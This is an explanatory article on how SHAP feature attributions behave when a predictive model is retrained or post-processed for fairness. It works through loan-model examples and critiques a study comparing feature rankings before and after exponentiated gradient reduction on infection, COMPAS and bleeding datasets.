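# Do feature attributions still hold after a model is made fairer, and why do equally accurate models give different ones?

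## What does a feature attribution claim, and what does a fairness intervention change?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to estimate whether a child has an infection, and American courts have used one, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some models are simple enough to understand directly. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see from the weights how each input affects the prediction. Many other models combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees, and a person would learn very little from reading the trees one by one.

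A feature attribution is one way around this. It gives each input, or feature, a number for how much that feature contributed to the model's output. It is called a post-hoc explanation because an analyst computes the numbers from the finished model instead of reading them off its structure. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the attribution method that most of the research discussed here uses, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define an explanation as an "interpretable approximation of the original model". An explanation therefore describes a particular model, and it may no longer hold if that model changes.

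Making a model fairer is one reason its feature attributions change. A lender whose model approves one racial group less often than another may alter the training data, the training procedure or the outputs to narrow the gap. Any such alteration is a fairness intervention. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) point out that doctors may hesitate to rely on a model whose explanations shift after an intervention, and they ask whether the explanations remain valid. The answer depends on what the attributions measure and what "valid" means.

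### A loan model

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income, debt ratio (the share of income that goes to paying debts) and neighbourhood to predict the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is 0.55 or above.

Race, the protected attribute across which the lender wants to measure fairness, is not an input to the model. But people of different races tend to live in different neighbourhoods in this lender's city, so the model can still depend on race by using neighbourhood as a proxy. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such features "redundant encodings" of the protected attribute, and say they are why leaving that attribute out is not enough to make the model fair.

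### Computing a SHAP value

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds on joining. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The analyst starts with every feature unknown, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A model cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst fills in each unknown feature with values from a set of reference cases, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions.

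Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Leave neighbourhood aside, and let income and debt ratio each take two values. The model's predictions are then:

| | Low debt ratio | High debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Suppose the background data consists of four applicants, one for each cell, so the average prediction is 0.60. The applicant who wants an explanation has a low income and a low debt ratio. The model's prediction for her is 0.50, and the lender turns her down.

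If the analyst reveals her income first, the prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the average of the bottom row (−0.15). Revealing the debt ratio then raises it to 0.50 (+0.05). In the other order, revealing the debt ratio raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.70, the average of the left column (+0.10), and revealing income then lowers it to 0.50 (−0.20).

| Order of revealing | Income | Debt ratio | Total |
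|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt ratio | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Debt ratio, then income | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of the two orders (SHAP value) | −0.175 | +0.075 | −0.10 |

The order matters here because the two features interact. A high income instead of a low one adds 0.40 to the prediction when the debt ratio is low, but only 0.20 when the debt ratio is high. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages the results from both. In a linear model with independent features, the order would make no difference, and each SHAP value, as Lundberg and Lee note, is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

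For any number of features n, write v(B) for the average prediction when the features in a set B have the applicant's own values and the background data supply the rest. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, and B is the set of features that come before i in the order in question. In words, it is the average change in the prediction at the moment when feature i comes in. Many orders share the same B, so textbooks often group them and give each set the weight |B|! (n − |B| − 1)! / n!, which is the fraction of orders in which exactly those features come first. The full loan model has six orders. Ten features have more than 3.6 million, and software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

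The result in the last column of the table holds in general. Within any single order, the changes lead step by step from the average prediction to the applicant's own, so they add up to the difference between the two, and averaging over orders preserves this sum. SHAP values therefore always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. This also means that each value is relative to the background data. If the analyst had used only the two high-income applicants as background, the average prediction would have been 0.75 and the SHAP value of income −0.35, twice as large, for the same applicant and model.

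Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the treatment of unknown features is settled, SHAP values are the only way to divide a prediction into a sum that has local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second, consistency, is that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever the other inputs, its SHAP value must not fall. This gives some justification for comparing attributions before and after a model is changed. However, consistency does not cover a feature that contributes more alongside some inputs and less alongside others, and a lender could cause such mixed changes by retraining its model for fairness.

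### From one applicant to a ranking

Published comparisons of models mostly use rankings of features over a whole population. To get one, the analyst computes SHAP values for many cases, drops the signs and takes the mean. The result is the feature's global importance. For the four applicants in the example:

| Applicant | Prediction | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt ratio | 0.90 | +0.175 | +0.125 |
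| High income, high debt ratio | 0.60 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Low income, low debt ratio | 0.50 | −0.175 | +0.075 |
| Low income, high debt ratio | 0.40 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Mean absolute value (global importance) | | 0.150 | 0.100 |

With the signs left in, both columns would average zero. Without them, income ranks above debt ratio.

A global ranking doesn't show how a feature's importance varies between individuals. For the second applicant, the two features matter equally, regardless of their global order. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a stronger version of this in a mortality model trained on 14,407 participants in an American health survey. Some medical measurements had low global importance because few people had out-of-range values, but those values greatly changed the predictions for the people who had them. A ranking also omits the size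 of the gaps between features. Importances of 0.150 and 0.100 produce the same order as 0.101 and 0.100, but a tiny change in the model could reverse the second pair.

### Two measures of fairness

Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 past borrowers, half from each of two racial groups, and already knows who repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 60 | 40 |
| of whom the model approves | 48 | 24 |
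| Borrowers who defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| of whom the model approves | 12 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 36% |
| True positive rate (approvals among those who repaid) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate (approvals among those who defaulted) | 30% | 20% |

Demographic parity requires the groups to have equal rates of approval (the positive prediction), regardless of who repaid. The demographic parity difference is the gap between these rates, here 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Here the gaps in these rates are 0.20 and 0.10, and the equalized odds difference is the larger gap, 0.20. The ideal value of both measures is zero.

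A model can satisfy equalized odds without satisfying demographic parity. If the lender changed the model so that Group B also had approval rates of 80% for repayers and 30% for defaulters, it would approve 32 of Group B's repayers and 18 of its defaulters, 50 people in all. The equalized odds difference would be zero, but the demographic parity difference would still be 0.10. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it, here by approving 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. But their own measure, equalized odds, takes the repayment record at face value. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used fairness toolkit, recommends demographic parity when the data misrepresent the world or accurately describe an unjust one, but adds that achieving it does not automatically make a classifier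 fair.

Both measures depend only on predictions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they do not use the features or the model's internal form. Two models could therefore have the same fairness scores and accuracy while one depended mostly on income and the other mostly on debt ratio. A fairness target, much like an accuracy target, does not determine the attributions. Statisticians call the set of nearly equally accurate models in a given class its Rashomon set.

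### Three places to intervene

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on methods for reducing such gaps and sorted the methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling some past borrowers near the borderline between approval and refusal. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal error rates to what training minimises. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs without changing the model itself, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. In-processing was the most common, with 212 publications, against 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Some publications combined more than one type.

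SHAP calculates attributions from a model, a case to explain and a set of background data. Retraining on altered data or with a fairness penalty replaces the model. A new threshold changes the decision but may leave the underlying score unchanged. The effect on the attributions therefore depends on the kind of intervention and on whether the analyst explains the score or the decision.

### Three things "valid" can mean

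Say the lender computed its ranking, income above debt ratio, in January, and retrained the model for fairness in March. Someone who wonders whether the January explanation is valid could have any of these questions in mind:

1. Is it faithful to the model it came from? That is, do the numbers reflect what the January model computes?
2. Does it still fit the altered model? That is, would the March model give the same numbers, or at least the same signs or the same ranking?
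3. Is it true of the world? That is, does income have the connection with repayment that the numbers suggest, beyond this one model?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. The January attributions may be faithful to the January model but wrong about the March model. A new explanation computed in March will then differ from the old one, though each can be faithful to its own model. So a difference between explanations does not by itself show that the explanation method has failed.

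An attribution can also fail to be faithful to the model. The rejected applicant's two attributions, −0.175 and +0.075, cannot reproduce the table of four predictions, and they don't show that income matters more when the debt ratio is low. An analyst can also fill in an unknown feature in more than one way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, observe that Shapley's rule yields many attributions, depending on how the analyst applies it to the model and the data.

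Researchers often confuse the first and third questions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes work on interpretability for mixing up auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two goals can require different attributions of the same model. It compares two ways of treating unknown features. One draws replacement values without regard to the known features, as in the loan example. The other draws only values that tend to occur with the known ones, so a feature can receive credit through its correlations even if the model never uses it.

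The first test used a model of loan default trained on records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, the researchers set the features to their average values one by one, in order of SHAP value, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking that ignores correlations. The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. In this test, the ranking that spreads credit among correlated features recovered more of those 40 genes. Both tests used linear models. The loan test measured success by the model's own output, so by design it favours faithfulness to the model, and it doesn't show whether a real applicant would become more likely to repay.

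An explanation can also describe a model correctly and still be badly wrong about causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 software subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP correctly gave bug reports a positive contribution, because the model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who reported more bugs. But in the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into bugs made it less likely, so adding bugs would have lowered renewals. Bug reports predicted renewal because customers who needed the product more were more likely both to report bugs and to renew.

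The same difficulty arises in lending. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, simulates lending data in which women's incomes are under-reported. The model predicted more defaults among women, and SHAP attributed the gap to reported income. It would also have done so if women had really earned less. The tutorial acknowledges that the attribution alone does not distinguish a recording error from a real difference in pay, so the lender would have to check the incomes.

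## Does an explanation made before the intervention still describe the model afterwards?

An explanation made before a fairness intervention usually doesn't describe the model afterwards, because most interventions replace the function it explained. The main exception is a change of approval threshold, which leaves the score and its attributions unchanged. Even so, the old attributions may no longer explain the decision.

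A linear score can show both cases. Suppose the lender scores applicants by 0.6a + 0.4b, where a is income and b is neighbourhood wealth, both scaled so that the average is zero. One applicant has a = b = −1. Each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from the mean, so income gets −0.6, neighbourhood gets −0.4, and her score is −1.0. The lender then retrains for fairness, and the score becomes 0.7a + 0.1b, which relies much less on the proxy, neighbourhood wealth. Her attributions are now −0.7 and −0.1, and her score is −0.8. The attributions keep their signs and order but change in size. Her neighbourhood's share of her shortfall falls from 40% in January, before the retraining, to 12.5% in March.

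Now suppose the lender keeps the old score and instead lowers the threshold for her group from −0.9 to −1.1. With a score of −1.0, she was refused before and is now approved. Her attributions are still −0.6 and −0.4, both negative even though she is approved.

### Retraining on altered data

A common form of pre-processing, reweighing, gives some past cases more influence on training than others. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, tried it on simulated loan applications. A case from group g with outcome y gets the weight

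w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

which is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. If the lender's training data had the same make-up as its 200 test borrowers, the repayers in Group A and the defaulters in Group B (60 people each) would get a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. The defaulters in Group A and the repayers in Group B (40 each) would get 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. All four combinations then count as 50 people, and group no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data.

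Reweighing doesn't change what the features mean, but the lender has to train a new model, and the formula doesn't limit how much the attributions can change. In the simulation, automatic reweighing usually improved fairness only a little when the model trained on all the data at once. A small change in fairness doesn't guarantee similar attributions, because fairness measures don't use the features. The analyst also needs to use the same background data for both explanations, without the new weights, or some of the difference between them will come from the background.

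Other pre-processing methods change the features themselves, so the feature names in an explanation can mislead. The Correlation Remover, described in Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide, uses linear regression to predict each feature from the protected attribute, subtracts the part it can predict, and drops the protected attribute from the data. If Group A's average income is 50,000, Group B's is 40,000, and the groups are equally large, the method subtracts 5,000 from every income in Group A and adds 5,000 to every income in Group B. An applicant from Group A and one from Group B who both earn 45,000 then enter the model with "incomes" of 40,000 and 50,000.

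If the retrained model is linear and adds 0.02 to the score for every 1,000 of adjusted income, the applicant from Group B gets a SHAP value of +0.10 for "income", although she earns exactly the average. An analyst could instead treat the adjustment and the model as a single function of actual income and race. Income would then get zero, and race would get the whole +0.10. Both explanations are faithful, but they concern different inputs. The lender would mislead her by telling her that her income had helped. According to the guide, the method removes only linear relationships, so a tree model may still use nonlinear ones.

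### Exponentiated gradient reduction, step by step

Exponentiated gradient reduction is the in-processing method to understand here, because Anderson and Visweswaran used it to produce the models whose explanations they compared. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, designed it to work with any training algorithm that accepts weighted cases. It looks for the lowest error that keeps the gaps between groups within a chosen limit, by minimising

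error + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − limitₖ)

where each λₖ is a price on breaking one fairness constraint. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks a model to make the sum small and the other picks prices to make it large. A round of the game goes as follows:

1. Set the prices. They start out equal across the constraints.
2. Turn the prices into a cost for each possible decision on each training case.
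3. Train a model that minimises the total cost.
4. Measure that model's violations and raise the prices of the constraints that it breaks. A price grows exponentially with the accumulated violation (hence the method's name), subject to a cap on the total.
5. Average all the models so far, and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could improve its position by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise begin another round.

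The second step matters most. Suppose the constraint is demographic parity, a wrong decision normally adds 1 to the loss, and the current fairness penalties add 0.2 for approving anyone in Group A and subtract 0.2 for approving anyone in Group B.

| Training case | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cheaper decision | Weight (difference in cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
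| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The training algorithm receives the lower-cost decision as the correct label and the difference in cost as the weight. As in reweighing, Group A's defaulters and Group B's repayers get more weight. If the adjustment rose above 1, refusing would become the lower-cost decision even for Group A's repayers, and the algorithm would train on reversed labels. Each round can therefore produce a noticeably different model.

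The method returns the whole collection, with a probability attached to each member. To decide a case, it draws one member at random and applies it. Agarwal and colleagues allow randomisation because a mixture can reach combinations of accuracy and fairness that no single member reaches. The individual members also need not be fair. If one approves 56% of Group A and 44% of Group B, and another does the reverse, an even mixture of the two approves 50% of each group.

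### Which of these models does an analyst explain?

After exponentiated gradient reduction, "the fair model" could refer to several things. In Fairlearn, the toolkit that Anderson and Visweswaran used, the result contains a list of models and their weights. The software draws a model at random for each applicant, so running it twice on the same data can give different decisions. An analyst could explain one of the models, which is an ordinary model but may have made only some of the decisions. She could also explain the probability that the weighted mixture of models approves each applicant. That probability is fixed, but explaining it doesn't show how any particular decision was made. Running SHAP directly on the random decisions would give a noisy estimate of the attributions for that probability.

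The probability is also a different kind of quantity from the original model's score. Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* computes it as the weighted share of members that approve the applicant. Suppose three equally weighted members give an applicant scores of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, and each approves above 0.50. The average score is 0.37, but the probability of approval is 0.67. SHAP values for the original score would therefore differ from SHAP values for this probability even if the intervention had changed nothing.

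Anderson and Visweswaran don't specify which of these they explained. They report using KernelSHAP for logistic regression, TreeSHAP for random forests and XGBoost (another kind of tree ensemble), and DeepSHAP for neural networks. TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP use the internal structure of a tree ensemble or a network, so they would most naturally have been run on individual members. But Anderson and Visweswaran don't say which members they analyzed or whether they combined the results, which affects how to interpret the ranking shifts they report.

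Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that the method's randomness may affect their explanations. They plotted Shapley values for a randomly chosen simulated applicant before and after exponentiated gradient reduction. In the least biased simulation, loan history dominated the original model's output, and afterwards the credit was spread across more features. In the most biased one, the strongest interaction between two features remained after the intervention. Some contributions turned negative. They say the patterns held in most cases, but the published plots show single applicants, so they give little evidence of how common the patterns are.

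Grid search, which Agarwal and colleagues offer as an alternative, avoids the ambiguity by producing a single deterministic model. It trains one model for each of a range of fixed penalties for unfairness, then keeps the model with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. On test data, this model performed about as well as the mixture, but the number of penalty combinations grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues think requires too much computation. Grid search also has an advantage for large models because, as *FIFA* (2022) points out, the mixture has to store all its intermediate models to make predictions.

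### New thresholds for an old score

Group-specific thresholds are the simplest kind of post-processing. Hardt and colleagues define a post-processed decision as one that depends on the features only through the old score and the person's group, possibly with some randomness. The score function doesn't change, so its SHAP values are identical if the background data is the same. This requires the lender to keep the same trained model. Fairlearn's tool for choosing thresholds retrains the supplied model by default, but it has a setting to turn this off.

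What the old attributions can't explain is why the lender now approves the applicant with a score of −1.0. For that, an analyst has to explain the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and include group as an input. Let the background data be eight applicants, one for each combination of a = ±1, b = ±1 and the two groups. Under the old thresholds the lender approves six of the eight, and under the new ones seven. The applicant's SHAP values are then:

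| What is explained | Income | Neighbourhood | Group | Output minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, before and after | −0.600 | −0.400 | 0 | −1.000 |
| Decision, before | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.750 |
| Decision, after | −0.083 | −0.083 | +0.292 | +0.125 |

Even before the intervention, the score and the decision have different explanations. Income contributes more to the score, but both features contribute equally to the refusal, because a high value of either one would have been enough for approval. After the intervention, her group membership contributes most to the decision but is still absent from the explanation of the score. Lenders may also care about this for legal reasons, because separate thresholds could count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law, according to Fairlearn's guide.

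*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) analyzes decisions in this way on census income data, but it divides a group's true positive rate among the features instead of one person's decision. After post-processing for equalized odds, the features' contributions differed less between men and women than before. An analysis of the underlying score would have shown no change.

Sometimes no feature explains the decision. Fairlearn usually has to choose at random between two thresholds to match the groups' rates exactly. In its hospital readmission example, which aims for equal true positive rates for men and women, women who score above 0.110 always get a positive prediction, and those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with probability 0.371. Two women with identical records and identical attributions can therefore get different predictions.

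Equalized odds can require even more randomness. In a second version of the example, with race as the protected attribute, the procedure replaces the score with a coin toss in 44.5% of predictions for Asian patients and 7.1% for Caucasian patients. The toss comes up positive 51.1% of the time. With these tosses, which a faithful explanation of the score leaves out, an Asian patient with the highest possible score would get a positive prediction only about 78% of the time, and one with the lowest possible score would still get one about 23% of the time.

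Some post-processing methods change the score. For example, the lender could have kept a threshold of −0.9 for everyone and added 0.2 to the scores of the applicant's group, which would give the same decisions as the lower threshold. But the score would then depend on group membership, which would get a SHAP value of +0.1 for this applicant if half the background cases were in her group. Other methods reshape each group's whole distribution of scores to match a common one. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, object that these methods make the model depend explicitly on the protected attribute and make it harder to explain. The analyst therefore has to find out whether a post-processing intervention changed the score.

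### The original model plus a correction

When the score does change, the old explanation can still be useful as one part of the new one. Call the original score f and the new score f + δ, so that δ is the correction. In the linear example,

δ = (0.7a + 0.1b) − (0.6a + 0.4b) = 0.1a − 0.3b

For the applicant with a = b = −1, the SHAP values of the correction are −0.1 for income and +0.3 for neighbourhood. Adding them to the original attributions gives the new ones:

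| | Income | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Correction | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| New score | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

This also works for non-linear models. SHAP values are computed from the average predictions v(B), and the average of f + δ is the average of f plus the average of δ. Each change in v when a feature is revealed therefore splits into a part from f and a part from δ, and so does the mean of these changes over all orders of revealing the features. Franks and Miroshnikov state this property, called linearity, both for SHAP values that ignore correlations when filling in unknown features and for those that account for them.

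Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, propose an intervention that leaves the original model, and therefore its explanation, unchanged. They freeze that model and use an existing fairness method to train only a correction, so an analyst can explain the original, the correction and the corrected model separately. They tested this on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. The original model and the correction were both small neural networks. The explanation of the correction showed that the intervention had removed some of the predictive power of sex, marital status and family relationship. If they had trained a new model for fairness instead, an analyst would have had to find this by subtracting the original model's explanation from the new one's.

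Training a correction instead of a fresh model seems to reduce accuracy very little. On the census data, with a demographic parity difference of at most 0.02, the method of Agarwal and colleagues reached 83.29% accuracy when it trained a fresh model and 83.35% when it trained a correction. On the COMPAS data, with another fairness method, corrections were sometimes less accurate than fresh models, by up to about 1.4 percentage points under demographic parity. The test set had only about 1,050 people, so this is a difference of roughly 15 predictions.

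Linearity also limits how much the correction can change an explanation. If the correction never moves the score by more than 0.05 in either direction, then no v(B) moves by more than 0.05, and no SHAP value by more than 0.10. The 0.05 limit has to hold for the artificial applicants that SHAP creates when it fills in unknown features, as well as for real ones, because two models that agree closely on every real applicant can still have quite different attributions if they disagree on the artificial ones.

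The addition requires the same background data and the same output scale throughout. Begley and colleagues train the correction on the log-odds scale to keep the corrected probabilities between 0 and 1. A correction of +1 on that scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.90 only to 0.96. An analyst can add attributions on the log-odds scale, or define the correction as the difference between the two probabilities and add attributions on the probability scale, but she can't mix the scales. The choice of SHAP algorithm can also matter. One version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features using the branches of each tree, and Franks and Miroshnikov note that it isn't linear in the model. Its values for an ensemble are still the sum of its values for the individual trees, so the decomposition works if the correction consists of trees.

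Global importance does not add up in this way, because it averages absolute values. If a and b are always either 1 or −1, neighbourhood has an importance of 0.4 in the original score and 0.3 in the correction. These sum to 0.7, but neighbourhood's importance in the new score is 0.1, because its contributions to the original score and the correction have opposite signs. An analyst therefore can't recover the new ranking from the two sets of importances alone. She needs the signed values for each applicant, and has to add them before taking absolute values.

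The same loss of information affects mixtures. Because the mixture's probability of approval is a weighted average of its members' votes, its SHAP values are the same weighted average of the SHAP values for those votes. Suppose one member approves applicants with a = 1 and b = 1, another approves those with a = −1 and b = 1, and the mixture uses each half the time. With the four combinations of a and b as background, an applicant with a = b = 1 gets:

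| | Income | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Member that approves high incomes | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Member that approves low incomes | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Mixture | 0 | +0.250 |

The mixture approves half of the applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods regardless of their income, so the correct attribution for income in the mixture is zero. But for each of those applicants, income determined the decision of whichever member the software drew.

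## How far do feature rankings move when fairness is enforced?

The most direct evidence comes from Anderson and Visweswaran, who ranked features by global importance before and after an intervention and calculated the rank correlation. For logistic regression, the correlation was 0.95 or 0.96 on all three datasets. For a neural network, it was 0.61, 0.67 and 0.91. But the study doesn't separate the effect of fairness from the effect of retraining, and its lowest correlations come from models that also became much less accurate.

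### Three datasets and four kinds of model

The infection data cover feverish children aged two or younger at a Pittsburgh hospital, and the models predict which children have a urinary tract infection. These data have seven yes-or-no features, including race. The COMPAS data, on reoffending, have nine features. The bleeding data have 210 features from the health records of patients who take anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat, and the models predict which patients will go to hospital with a major bleed within a year.

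For each dataset, Anderson and Visweswaran trained a logistic regression, a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network. They then used exponentiated gradient reduction to limit the equalized odds difference between Black and non-Black people. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Equalized odds difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 7 | 387 | 0.294 to 0.536 | 0.033 to 0.159 |
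| COMPAS | 9 | 2,037 | 0.309 to 0.401 | 0.029 to 0.065 |
| Bleeding | 210 | 15,959 | 0.002 to 0.077 | 0.002 to 0.044 |

The intervention clearly reduced unfairness on the infection and COMPAS data, but the bleeding data had little unfairness to remove. The next table gives each model's accuracy and the correlation between its feature rankings before and after the intervention, for everyone and for each racial group.

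| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation, everyone | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Infection, random forest | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Infection, XGBoost | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Infection, neural network | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
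| COMPAS, random forest | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bleeding, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Bleeding, random forest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Bleeding, XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Bleeding, neural network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

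Feature rankings can change more within one group than they do overall. The neural network's correlation on the bleeding data was 0.91 for all patients but 0.76 for non-Black patients. The non-Black ranking changed more in eight of the twelve comparisons and the Black ranking in the other four, so neither group consistently had the larger change.

A fairness score poorly predicts how much explanations differ between groups. In experiments with other models, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) found that the equalized odds gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in these differences.

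### When has a ranking changed?

A rank correlation is easier to judge when translated back into moves. If d is the number of places a feature moves and n is the number of features,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With seven features, this is 1 − Σd²/56. If two neighbours trade places, each moves one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.96. The logistic regression's ranking on the infection data therefore changed as little as a ranking can. The random forest's 0.93 corresponds to two such swaps. The neural network's 0.61 is a much bigger change, which would result, for example, if the top feature fell to fifth place, the four features below it each moved up one, and the last two swapped.

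Anderson and Visweswaran nevertheless describe the random forest's two swaps as a significant difference. They tested each correlation against the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated, and when they couldn't reject it, they concluded that the ranking had changed. This is a mistake, because failing to reject that hypothesis is not evidence that the rankings differ.

In this case, the evidence suggests that the rankings are similar. Seven features have 5,040 possible orders, and only 17 of them have a correlation of 0.93 or higher with a given ranking, so an unrelated ranking would come this close about 0.3% of the time. The result counted as a change only because the test used a very strict significance level, 0.001.

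How high a correlation must be to pass their test depends heavily on the number of features. The usual approximation gives these minimum values, which reproduce every significance mark in their results:

| Features | Minimum correlation at the 0.01 level | At the 0.001 level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 210 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

All of the rankings on the bleeding data passed, and Anderson and Visweswaran call them stable, but a correlation of 0.3 would have been enough to pass. For non-Black patients, the neural network's correlation of 0.76 means that features moved by about 42 places out of 210 (root mean square). In the random forest's ranking on the infection data, which they count as changed, features moved by less than one place out of seven on the same measure. Relative to the length of the list, features moved almost twice as far in the neural network's ranking.

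This doesn't prove that the explanation of the bleeding model changed in a way that doctors would notice. Many of the 210 features may have almost no importance, so tiny changes would be enough to reorder them, and the correlation gives them as much weight as the leading features. The correlation can also miss a change at the top. If the ten most important features traded places with the next ten, it would still be 0.999, although the top-10 overlap would be zero. Top-k overlap would have been more informative for a list this long, but the study doesn't include it.

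### Rankings from models that stopped working

The neural network on the infection data had the lowest correlation in the study, 0.61. It had also almost stopped detecting infections. Its recall (true positive rate) fell from 0.529 to 0.0145, or from 73 to 2 of the 138 infected children in the test set. It flagged only five of the 387 children, three of them wrongly.

Such a model does well on equalized odds because it flags almost nobody in either group. Its new ranking may be faithful, but no hospital would use the model. Anderson and Visweswaran infer that only a network with poor predictions could satisfy the fairness constraint. That seems too strong, since the random forest trained under the same constraint still detected 57% of infections. The network may instead have trained badly.

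The four fairer infection models were right 62% to 65% of the time, about as often as a model that predicted "no infection" for every child, which would be right for 249 of the 387 (64%). Apart from the neural network, they still predicted infection better than chance, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, against 0.78 before the intervention. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A ranking shift in this dataset could therefore reflect worse predictions as well as fairer ones.

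On the COMPAS data, the neural network's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and its recall fell from 0.65 to 0.52, so both of its low correlations came with a large loss of performance.

The random forest and XGBoost models on the COMPAS data are better evidence. Their accuracy fell by only one or two points, while the equalized odds difference fell by at least 0.24. The correlations between their feature rankings before and after were 0.85 and 0.88. With nine features, a correlation of 0.85 would result if one feature moved three places, another moved two, and the features they passed each moved one. This is a moderate change that would matter to someone relying on the old order, but the explanation would remain largely the same.

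### The bleeding data

On the bleeding data, accuracy didn't fall and the overall correlations were all above 0.9, which looks reassuring. However, the performance figures don't match the proportion of patients who bled. Chaudhary, Nourelahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Predicts Bleeding Risk in Atrial Fibrillation Patients*, report that only 553 of the 24,468 patients in this cohort, or 2.3%, had a major bleed within a year.

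About half of the test cases were bleeding cases, based on the logistic regression's scores. If p is the share of bleeding cases, a recall of 0.70 means the model missed 0.30p. A precision of 0.67 means a third of its positive predictions were false alarms, which adds about 0.34p. The total error is therefore about 0.64p. Since accuracy was 0.68, the total error must also equal 0.32, which makes p about one half.

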